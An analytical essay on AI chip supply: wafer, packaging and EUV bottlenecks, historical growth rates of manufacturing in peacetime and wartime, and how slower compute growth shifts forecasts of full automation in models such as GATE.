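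In January 2026 Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in the world, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Dean had forecast 18 million for the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which means that chipmakers added about 10 million. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and no chips drop out, the stock will closely follow Dean's forecast:

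| End of year | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's count, extended at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 million (counted) |
| 2026 | 40 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 103 million |

Dean's forecast has done well partly because two errors offset each other. He put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 million. He also expected it to roughly double in 2025, but it roughly tripled.

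The 2.5-fold trend may not last even until 2027. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, though the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in volume. In contrast, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

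The forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on wafer supply. If chip volume grows by 25 percent a year after 2027 and chips keep improving by 35 percent a year, as Dean assumed, the stock will reach about 690 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. That is close to the total implied by Epoch AI's 2024 median. If new compute instead keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach 1.6 billion.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth can continue to 2030, but lists chip or energy shortages among the credible reasons it might not. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also from Epoch AI, argues that growth will slow because developers can no longer just rent chips or buy them from stock. They now need new data centres and fabs, so each tenfold increase takes longer to plan and build than the last.

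Wafers became scarce sooner than either forecast predicted. TSMC's fabs were already nearly full in 2026, although Dean had thought wafer production was very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028.

### How much of the supply AI already takes

The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, up from 66 percent in 2024, according to Epoch AI. They also used 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, but only about 10 percent of leading-edge wafers (3 to 5 nanometers), up from 7.1 percent.

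In another estimate, Epoch AI puts the wafer share at 12 percent. This estimate uses a lag of 16 weeks, instead of 10, between a wafer leaving the fab and the finished chip shipping, so the same chips are compared with an earlier and smaller wafer supply. With either lag, the true share is somewhat higher, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* doesn't track designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

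AI's use of wafers has grown much faster than the total supply. Epoch AI's figures imply that world production at 3 to 5 nanometers rose from 2.5 million wafers in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025, or 53 percent. The four designers' use rose from about 180,000 to 380,000 wafers, or 116 percent. They took only about 15 percent of the additional wafers, so the supply left for phone makers and other customers also grew.

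Production probably can't grow by 53 percent a year for long. Dean cites reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer lines sometimes ran at as little as 70 percent of capacity. Raising that to the 96.6 percent TSMC reached in 2026 would increase output by 38 percent without a new fab, but only once. In addition, Epoch AI estimates wafer numbers by dividing TSMC's revenue by a fixed price, so any price increase looks like extra production.

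Memory makers have moved production capacity from other products to AI. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would double or triple that year, with much of the increase coming from production lines that had made ordinary memory.

Competition for processor wafers became more direct in 2026, as AI designers moved from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer chips. SemiAnalysis puts AI's share of 3-nanometer output at just under 60 percent in 2026. At the production rate of late 2025, that would be about 1.07 million wafers a year, nearly three times what the four designers covered by Epoch AI used across both generations in 2025. Accelerator production probably hasn't grown that fast. SemiAnalysis may also count the server processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators, which Epoch AI leaves out.

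TSMC's sales show the same shift. High-performance computing brought in 68 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21 percent, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). High-performance computing is a broader category than AI, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* points out. Smartphone revenue still grew 10 percent from the previous quarter.

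AI companies can outbid phone makers because wafers are a small part of an accelerator's cost. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, including $7 billion on processor wafers and $31.5 billion on HBM. Doubling wafer prices would have raised their component costs by only 13 percent. Phone makers are less able to pay higher prices. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive blamed expensive components, along with economic uncertainty, for weakness in consumer markets.

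### How fast capacity can grow

TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. In October it kept that range but raised its sales growth forecast to 44 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend about 40 percent more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach even the bottom of the range.

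TSMC's 2026 budget has grown much less than its need for equipment. The company's tool requirements reached 1.5 times the original estimate by the end of March and 1.9 times by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. The midpoint of the budget rose by only 15 percent. TSMC may be paying for many of the extra tools in 2027, or the extra tools may be cheaper than average. A modeller who used the 2026 budget to estimate future capacity could therefore miss much of the planned expansion.

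TSMC hasn't given a capital spending budget for 2027. Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October earnings call gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These would be increases of 21 to 45 percent over the midpoint for 2026. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by 15 percent a year and its wafer capacity by 8 percent, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. If the same ratio holds, annual spending growth of 21 to 45 percent would expand capacity by about 11 to 24 percent a year.

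The supply of EUV machines implies a similar figure. ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, puts ASML's output at about 70 a year, rising to about 100 by 2030, when the world would have about 700 machines.

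If output rises evenly from 70 in 2026 to 100 in 2030, ASML will deliver 425 machines over those five years, which implies that the world had about 275 at the start of 2026. The number of machines in use would then grow by 25 percent in 2026 and 17 percent in 2030. Growth would slow even though ASML's output rose every year, because the new machines would be added to a much larger stock.

*ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. If both increases apply to EUV, ASML could make about 118 EUV machines in 2028. If it then held output at that level, the world would have about 790 by the end of 2030, 13 percent more than in Patel's estimate. The number in use would grow by 26 or 27 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, and by 18 percent in 2030.

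ASML's chief executive said in October that the company's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully cover demand, and that it was looking for ways to add more than 30 percent in 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Boom treibt ASML weiter an* (2026). Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030.

The number of EUV machines is an imperfect measure of wafer capacity. Upgrades, for which ASML reports strong demand, let existing machines process more wafers, but newer processes need more EUV exposures per wafer. Still, both the spending forecasts and the machine counts suggest that leading-edge capacity will grow by about 20 percent a year in the late 2020s, far more slowly than AI's use of wafers grew in 2025.

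### What happens when AI has taken the other wafers

A simple calculation shows how long AI can keep growing faster than the fabs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI uses 20 percent of leading-edge wafers, its demand for wafers doubles every year and total capacity grows by 20 percent a year. AI's share is then multiplied by 2/1.2, or 1.67, each year. It goes from 20 percent to 33, 56 and 93 percent, and reaches 100 percent after about 3.2 years:

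years = ln(1/starting share) / ln(growth factor of AI demand / growth factor of capacity)

At that point chipmakers have no more wafers to shift from other products to AI, and annual growth in AI's wafer supply drops from 100 to 20 percent.

The table repeats the calculation with estimates from the sources. Growth of 116 percent is the four designers' increase in 2025. Growth of 85 percent would keep new compute growing 2.5-fold a year if each square millimetre of chip improves by Dean's 35 percent (2.5/1.35 = 1.85).

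| Case | AI's starting share | Yearly growth of AI's wafer demand | Yearly growth of capacity | Years until AI uses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 20% | 100% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Growth rates of 2025 continue | 10% | 116% | 53% | 6.7 |
| AI demand as in 2025, slower capacity growth | 10% | 116% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Demand that sustains 2.5-fold compute growth | 10% | 85% | 20% | 5.3 |

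If wafer capacity grows 20 percent a year from mid-2025, AI chips would use all of it by some point between mid-2029 and late 2030. The date depends less on AI's starting share of wafers than on the growth rates. Using Epoch AI's other estimate of that share, 12 percent, makes the date only about four months earlier.

The newest chips could reach the limit much sooner. If AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers rises to 86 percent in 2027, as SemiAnalysis projects, AI would need the entire supply by about the end of that year. Designers could then go back to 5-nanometer wafers for some chips, but they would get less computing power from each wafer.

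AI won't take every wafer, because data centres also need ordinary processors and some phone makers will pay to keep their supply. So growth would start to slow before AI's share reached 100 percent. Once chip volume grows only as fast as capacity, new compute grows by about 62 percent a year (1.2 × 1.35 = 1.62), compared with 150 percent now.

This slowdown is already visible in packaging, because AI uses nearly all of it. TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity grew by about 160 percent in 2024 and 87 percent in 2025, based on the midpoints of the estimates Epoch AI uses, and should grow by 43 percent in 2026. Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* cites Morgan Stanley's estimates that yearly volume will grow by 49 percent, from 670,000 wafers in 2025 to a million in 2026.

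For new compute to grow 2.5-fold in 2026, each packaging wafer would have to yield about 68 percent more computing power than in 2025. That seems possible in a year when Nvidia introduces a new chip generation, but hard to repeat every year. Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages five times the area a lithography machine can expose at once and is developing versions nine and 14 times that area. Fewer of these will fit on a wafer, though each will hold more processors and memory.

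Packaging capacity is still growing about twice as fast as leading-edge wafer capacity probably will. Growth in AI compute will therefore probably slow further if processor wafers become the scarcest input. HBM could slow it sooner, since the four designers already used 97 percent of the supply in the last quarter of 2025 and memory makers won't open most of their new cleanrooms until 2027 or 2028.

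### Growth that GATE would have made too expensive

In GATE, tripling the compute stock in one year means buying twice the existing stock (x = 2), if no chips are retired. At the default settings, the average new chip then costs 39 times its list price and the last one 125 times. Tripling a stock of 5 million H100-equivalents, at a list price of $30,000 each, would cost $11.7 trillion. Dean forecast that all spending on AI data centres in 2025 would be $400 billion, and the price of an H100 was falling.

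GATE counts better chips as faster expansion, but this explains only part of the gap. Removing a 35 percent improvement from the growth lowers x to about 1.5, and at that value the average chip still costs 21 times its list price.

A more important reason is that the industry didn't have to triple its fabs. Accelerators used about a tenth of leading-edge wafers, so chipmakers could double the supply of AI chips with idle lines and a small part of their new capacity. GATE doesn't track factory capacity, so it overstates the cost of expansion when AI chips use a small share of that capacity.

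Investors had also paid for much of the capacity before 2025. TSMC took years to build its 3- and 5-nanometer fabs, mostly for phones and other products. During the boom, it also opened packaging lines that it had begun building earlier. GATE counts the whole cost of fast growth in the year the chips arrive.

GATE's supply rule would be better if it let AI chip supply respond quickly while AI can take wafers from other products, and then added the delay of building new fabs. Simply lowering the model's adjustment cost to fit the cheap growth of 2025 would lead it to predict that compute could keep tripling at modest cost in 2030, when AI may be using most leading-edge wafers and any further growth will need new fabs.

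### Electricity as a rival limit

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to limit AI before chips did, and estimated that American AI data centres could have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. The 15 million H100-equivalents counted in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts worldwide. Dean's forecast requires 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027, so if chip supply follows his path, the power industry will have to expand much faster than Epoch AI assumed.

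But power may be easier to expand than leading-edge chip production. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that developers could add a lot of gas or solar generation within three to five years, and that power infrastructure would cost about 40 percent as much as the GPUs it served. More recently, Epoch AI found that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Local grid connections and permits can still delay individual sites.

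Patel expects the main bottleneck to move from power and data centres in 2024 and 2025 to wafers and memory from 2026, and then to EUV machines from 2028 to 2030. According to the interview notes, 3.5 EUV machines can make the chips for one gigawatt of AI computing in a year, so 700 machines working only for AI could make enough for 200 gigawatts a year. That is a sixth of US generating capacity. If chip output for AI ever reached that level, electricity would probably become the scarcer input again.

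Modelers shouldn't simply add the delays in power and chip supply, because developers can build power plants while chipmakers build fabs. If the power takes four years and the chips take three, the new compute starts running after four years, not seven.

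## The fastest sustained growth of manufacturing capacity on record

Chipmakers' budgets and ASML's plans imply that leading-edge capacity will grow by about 20 percent a year in the late 2020s. Those plans reflect how much firms expect to sell and how much capacity they are willing to risk building, so they don't show how fast the industry could grow if AI made chips far more valuable. A few other industries have faced nearly unlimited demand, and their growth rates give some idea of how fast manufacturers can expand when they are determined to.

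The comparison needs rules because the result depends heavily on which industries and dates are chosen. It counts physical units such as tonnes or gigawatts, because revenue also rises when prices do. Growth has to last at least five years, since one good year may only mean that idle factories restarted. Wartime surges are in a separate table because governments could order firms to change products. Each entry gives the starting size, because a tenfold increase is easier for an industry that makes ten machines a year than for one that makes ten thousand.

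### Peacetime growth

| Industry | Period | Yearly output or capacity at the start | At the end | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells produced | 2005 to 2010 | 1.8 GW | 24 GW | 68% | 1.3 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries for electric vehicles | 2019 to 2024 | 120 GWh | 950 GWh | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Solar panels installed | 2018 to 2023 | 100 GW | 450 GW | 35% | 2.3 years |
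| EUV machines sold | 2018 to 2023 | 18 | 53 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Chinese crude steel | 2000 to 2007 | 129 million tonnes | 490 million tonnes | 21% | 3.6 years |
| TSMC's wafer capacity | 2014 to 2023 | 8 million wafers | 16 million wafers | 8% | 9 years |

*All figures are rounded.*

Manufacturing capacity for solar cells grew fastest. Germany and other countries guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, while Chinese local governments and state banks helped manufacturers get land and credit. A cell factory uses a fairly short sequence of standard machines sold by several suppliers, so a firm with one working production line could buy another like it. Purified silicon still became a bottleneck, because the chemical plants that make it take longer to build. Its price reached several hundred dollars a kilogram in 2008, before enough new plants opened.

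Battery makers also produce one simple product in large numbers. They had two decades of experience making batteries for phones and laptops before electric cars took off, and Chinese subsidies to car buyers gave them a large market. Many firms compete to supply their materials and machinery.

Steel is a useful case because China was already a large producer in 2000, with about 15 percent of world output. Local governments offered land and cheap loans, and Chinese engineering firms could build standard blast furnaces themselves. Production grew 21 percent a year until 2007, but less than 8 percent a year over the next seven years.

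TSMC's capacity took nine years to double, though the company was expanding to meet ordinary demand and not trying to grow as fast as it could. ASML's EUV sales grew by 24 percent a year from 2018 to 2023 but by 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, so its growth rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. TSMC's advanced packaging has grown much faster than either, but for too short a time to count as sustained growth.

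### Wartime surges

| Case | Period | Start | End | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, by number | 1939 to 1944 | 2,100 | 95,300 | 114% | 11 months |
| US aircraft, by weight | 1940 to 1944 | 24.6 million pounds | 1,101 million pounds | 159% | 9 months |
| Floor space of US aircraft factories | 1940 to 1944 | 1 | About 12 | 86% | 13 months |
| Liberty ships | Four years from 1941 | 0 | 2,699 in total | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

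The official statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment* record 95,272 military aircraft produced in 1944. Production grew by a factor of 3.2 in 1941, 2.5 in 1942, 1.8 in 1943 and 1.1 in 1944. Part of that slowdown was deliberate, since the military took far fewer training planes in 1944 but 59 percent more heavy bombers.

*The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the US Army Air Forces, estimates that factory floor space grew perhaps twelvefold while the weight of aircraft produced grew 45-fold. Output per square foot therefore nearly quadrupled. On a logarithmic scale, new space accounts for about two thirds of the growth in output, and more intensive use of space for the rest.

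Much of that second part came from abandoning craft methods. Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each plane and adjusted parts as they went. By 1944 manufacturers had moving assembly lines and could employ people with little training. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labor to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), the airframe weight accepted per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. Chipmakers can't repeat this improvement, because fabs already use highly automated mass production and TSMC's fabs run day and night at almost full capacity.

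New aircraft plants still took time to ramp up. North American Aviation broke ground on its Kansas City bomber plant in March 1941 and delivered 435 bombers from it in 1942, 1,701 in 1943 and 3,012 in 1944. Ford had great resources and long experience of mass production, but its Willow Run plant delivered only 24 bombers in 1942. Ford had started later than most other manufacturers and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had originally sought. By 1944 Willow Run was making almost 4,000 bombers a year. Tesla and SpaceX, which also know how to manufacture but have never run a fab, could ramp up Terafab in a similar way.

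*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares growth in production before and after several sudden jumps in demand. American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, and Soviet tank production from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. American and European production of artillery shells was flat before Russia invaded Ukraine and grew 1.7-fold a year afterwards. In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, the yearly growth factor was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high after the jump in demand as before it.

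That acceleration would raise TSMC's growth from 8 percent a year to about 50 to 140 percent. This is probably far too high, because wartime governments could convert car factories to make military vehicles, while no other industry has factories that chipmakers could quickly convert into leading-edge fabs. Taking wafers from phone makers doesn't add leading-edge capacity either.

Synthetic rubber is a closer parallel, because it needed specialised new plants. American output grew 4.65-fold a year during the war, but it started from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière note that building the industry took four years, even with massive government funding and wartime urgency.

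### What the Liberty shipbuilders learned

Sixteen American shipyards built the Liberty ship, a standard welded cargo vessel. Workers made large parts of each ship away from the berth where they assembled the hull, which freed the berth sooner for the next ship. In Richmond, California, builders finished some ships before the shipyard itself, according to Invention and Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. Chipmakers can't finish chips before the factory is complete, because a wafer needs every tool on the line.

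Economists have long used these yards as an example of learning by doing, in which workers become more productive by repeating a task. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, tested that explanation with new data from National Archives records on the yards' investment and the quality of the ships. He found that accounting for the added capital changed the estimates of learning, and that part of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality.

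His 1997 working paper reports that at Calship, one of the largest yards, capital per worker rose along with output per worker. Ships also became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. Learning may still have mattered, but crediting it with the whole gain overstates how much a manufacturer can achieve by repetition alone.

The other two sources of growth, adding capital and lowering quality, would be hard to repeat in fabs. Equipment already makes up most of a fab's cost, so adding capital mostly means buying more of the scarce tools. Lowering quality is also less useful for chips, although designers can sometimes switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest.

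### How far the comparison holds

A fab is harder to reproduce than any plant in the two tables. A leading-edge fab needs machines from ASML, which depends on one company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. The American aircraft industry had more than 162,000 subcontractors by one estimate, so if one was late, a manufacturer could often look for another machine shop.

The precision required to make chips also makes it harder for new suppliers to enter. Denain and Rivière expect output of the precision gears in robot joints to expand quickly. They contrast these gears, which are made to micrometre tolerances without cleanrooms, with semiconductors, which need cleanrooms and nanometre tolerances. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while an average fab takes 22 months to begin production.

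AI companies could spend far more relative to the size of the task. American aircraft production in 1944 was worth $16.7 billion, or 7 to 8 percent of national output, while TSMC's 2026 capital budget is less than 0.1 percent of world output. Building enough capacity to match the world's 3.8 million leading-edge wafers of 2025 would cost about $180 billion at IBS's estimate for 2-nanometer fabs, or roughly three times TSMC's 2026 budget. Governments or AI companies could afford to double capacity several times if somebody could supply the tools.

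AI labour might also relieve a shortage of management, which money couldn't relieve in the 1940s. The five leading American airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 at the end of 1943. A study quoted in *The Production Record* concluded that the time needed to expand management was one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion. AI systems could take on scheduling, purchasing and engineering calculations without years of recruitment. The organisation 80,000 Hours expects AI companies to assign hundreds of millions of AI workers to speed up chip production.

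The timing weakens this argument. AI systems able to run a fab project would already be close to doing most cognitive work, and the fabs they helped start would take years to open. These systems could contribute sooner by raising output at existing fabs or finding faults in new ones. ASML's main difficulty is also partly physical production, which AI without capable robots can only help organise.

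### Doubling times in an automated economy

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast industry could grow once machines do all the work. He uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He replaces workers with robots and computers, assumes the economy reinvests everything it makes, and calculates the fastest growth today's production methods allow. In his model, physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included.

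His technical series begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. In its model, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if factories run at their emergency rate. This assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and allows for costlier mining. The delays are short partly because they are measured from the average payment date rather than the start of construction. The paper describes the result as in line with several earlier estimates, including one by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought.

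Both assumptions are too generous for chips. Fabs take longer to build, and they already run too close to capacity to gain much from an emergency schedule. At present operating hours, Binder's model gives continuous growth of 0.56 a year before delays. Using this as the reinvestment rate in the fixed-delay growth equation gives a rough estimate for an economy in which all capital took as long as a fab:

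| Delay | Growth a year, with compounding | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.2 years |
| Two years | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Three years | 29% | 2.7 years |

Chip production could grow faster than this for a while if it received a larger share of investment. Binder argues similarly, in reply to a reader who suspected that leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck, that semiconductors are a small part of the capital the economy needs and that expanding the sector further can make up for its long lead times. Another reader suggested that production of older types of chips might be easy to expand, but EUV lithography might not be.

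Binder's reply is more convincing for growth over decades than for the first few years. Building more fabs can compensate for slow construction only after the toolmakers have expanded. His tables also group all semiconductors into one industry, so they can't show a shortage at ASML. He acknowledges that there may be such a bottleneck within a larger sector.

Even the automated economy needs several years to reach its full growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* starts from the present American economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow as fast as possible. Machinery production doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities take 2.4 years to double without construction delays and 5.6 years if all new capital takes a year to become productive. The next doubling takes only about two more years.

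All these calculations start at full automation, whose date GATE and Davidson's model are meant to estimate. Before that date, people still do some of the work, and their number can't double in two years. Growth of 29 to 36 percent a year is therefore better read as a rough upper limit for the years before full automation than as a forecast.

### Winners, small bases and idle capacity

Solar cells and batteries are famous because they grew quickly, so a table of such cases overstates what strong demand usually achieves. Airliner production has grown more slowly despite strong demand. Airbus had more than 8,000 aircraft on order at the end of 2024, but its deliveries grew by only 6.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2019 and, after the pandemic, were still below the 2019 level in 2024. Airliners are a closer comparison to EUV machines than solar cells are, because airliners have few possible engine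 suppliers and strict quality requirements.

Small industries also grow faster. Solar growth fell from 68 to 35 percent a year once the industry was more than 50 times its 2005 size. Leading-edge chipmaking isn't small in this sense, since it already takes most of the output of its most specialised suppliers. Steel after 2000 and solar after 2018 are therefore better guides to how fast it could grow than solar's early years.

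The tables also mix output with capacity. Leading-edge wafer production rose 53 percent in 2025, but part of that rise probably came from putting idle lines back to use. A modeller who treated the whole rise as new capacity would count those lines again every year.

Counting EUV machines somewhat understates the growth in capacity, because newer models handle more wafers an hour. ASML specified about 125 wafers an hour for the model it sold in 2017 and 220 for the one it introduced in late 2023. Newer manufacturing processes use up some of this gain.

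### A range for leading-edge capacity

A defensible range for growth in leading-edge capacity, sustained for at least five years, is 15 to 30 percent a year, which would double capacity every 2.6 to 5 years. The best central estimate until 2030 is about 20 percent a year, because companies have already planned most of the fabs and tools for that period.

The lower end is well above TSMC's past growth of 8 percent because demand is much stronger now. Even on Dylan Patel's slower schedule for ASML, the number of EUV machines in use grows by 17 percent in 2030. Capacity could grow slightly less than that if each wafer needs more exposures. Growth below 15 percent for several years would probably require a slump in AI demand or a serious failure at a supplier.

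For the upper end, suppose ASML sells 70 EUV machines in 2026 and then raises its sales by 24 percent a year, as it did from 2018 to 2023. The number in use would grow by about 25 percent a year through 2030. Faster machines could raise the growth in capacity to around 30 percent a year, after allowing for the extra exposures that newer chips need.

Matching solar's 35 percent annual growth just by adding machines would require about 120 new EUV machines in 2027, 160 in 2028 and almost 300 in 2030. ASML's announced expansion would let it make only about 118 in 2028. Growth that fast is very unlikely this decade unless chipmakers learn to use far fewer EUV exposures. It might be possible in the 2030s if ASML and its suppliers started building much larger factories now.

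Davidson's central assumption of 22 percent, or about 25 percent a year with compounding, falls within this range. The top of his range, 40 percent, or 49 percent with compounding, is hard to defend before full automation. His model also lets growth speed up as soon as investors recognize AI's potential. A more realistic setting would keep growth near 20 percent at first and let it approach 30 percent only after three or four years, when new fabs and toolmakers' new factories could be running.

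## Simulated delays: how far slow chip supply moves the date of full automation

Slow chip supply should push back the date of full automation, but no published run of GATE or Davidson's model shows how many years fab construction adds, because neither model delays extra chips until a new fab opens. In other published runs, compute grows more slowly for reasons other than fab construction, and milestones that come before full automation arrive one to seven years later.

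### What the published runs changed

GATE reaches full automation in 2034 with its median settings, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares its own model with others. When Epoch AI launched *GATE*, it said more loosely that the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. Epoch AI adds that GATE's results aren't its own forecasts.

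Potlogea and Ho ran a variant of GATE with the research wedge, uncertainty about automation and workers who can't change jobs. None of these alters chip supply, and the results give the economy's growth rate at each level of automation but no dates. Anyone could set a steeper adjustment cost in the online version of GATE and see how far the date of full automation moves, but that would measure the effect of a higher cost, not of a construction delay.

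With his original settings, Davidson's model predicted full automation in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that newer data move this date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. It is unclear how much of this shift of roughly a decade came from faster chip supply. Sensitivity tests on his model can't isolate the effect of factory construction time, because no single input represents it.

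The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when AI will automate AI research. When it replaced an earlier model, the median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a lab's best programmers and works 30 times as fast, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes about one year of that delay to slower projected growth in the leading lab's compute and staff, and another year to counting the compute that researchers need for experiments, which was left out of the old model. The group doesn't separate compute from staff in the first figure, and the model takes compute growth as an input without simulating chip production.

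*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports the largest delays. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate. In the paper's model, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon.

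Whitfill and his co-authors then replaced the steady compute trend with OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the projected arrival of AI that succeeds at one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

| Model | What changed | Milestone | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Nothing in chip supply | Full automation | None reported (default 2034) |
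| Davidson's model | Newer data on compute and algorithms | Full automation | From 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project | Slower growth of compute and staff | Superhuman coder | About 1 year later |
| AI Futures Project | Experiments need compute | Superhuman coder | About 1 year later |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's spending forecast | One-month tasks, 50% reliability | From 2029 to 2033 |
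| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's spending forecast | One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years later |

The study bases its slowdown on OpenAI's own spending projections, not on how long fabs take to build. It also assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate, so a shortage that raised chip prices would lengthen the delay. But according to the AI Futures Project, AI time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, more of the progress would happen before 2028, and the slowdown would cause a shorter delay.

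Assumptions unrelated to compute can matter far more than a one-year delay from slower compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last.

### A calculation in orders of magnitude

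An example shows why some goals slip much further than others. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, half from hardware and half from algorithms. After two years, chip supply tightens and hardware's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, total growth falls to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year when chip supply tightens. A goal that was four orders of magnitude away has two left at that point, and these take 2/0.7, or 2.9, years. AI therefore reaches the goal after 4.9 years instead of 4. A goal eight orders of magnitude away takes 10.6 years instead of 8.

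If algorithmic progress slows just as much, because researchers lack compute for experiments, total growth falls to 0.4 orders a year. The same goals then take 7 and 17 years. In general:

delay = orders left when supply tightens × (1/new growth − 1/old growth)

Each remaining order therefore costs an extra 0.43 years if algorithms keep their pace, and 1.5 years if they slow down with hardware. The date at which supply tightens also matters, because it determines how many orders remain:

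| Supply tightens after | 4 orders away, algorithms keep pace | 4 orders away, algorithms slow too | 8 orders away, algorithms keep pace | 8 orders away, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 years | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| 4 years | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |

*Delay in years.*

The assumed rates are roughly realistic. Algorithmic progress of half an order of magnitude a year is a 3.2-fold improvement. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, though with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Hardware growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year is 58 percent, close to the 62 percent a year at which new compute would grow once AI had taken nearly all leading-edge wafers.

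Distance also explains the pattern in the time-horizon study. AI reaches any given task length at 50 percent reliability before it does so at 80 percent, so more of the progress toward the easier goal happens while compute is still growing fast. In the study, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven if each tenfold increase in training compute adds less to the horizon than the one before.

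### How far away GATE's goal is

GATE assumes that developers must train AI with 10^36.5 effective operations before it can do every task at the lowest running cost. Epoch AI took that number from a 2020 study by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates on comparisons with biology, including the human brain and evolution. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. GATE therefore assumes that AI needs over a trillion times as much computation as a person to learn everything people do at work.

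The simulation starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ (10^25.7) operations, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude short of full automation. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. In *GATE*, running a model with up to 100,000 times as much computation can replace some of its training, and each two orders of magnitude of extra computation at this stage replace one order of training. The full 100,000-fold increase saves 2.5 orders, leaving about 8.3 to reach full automation.

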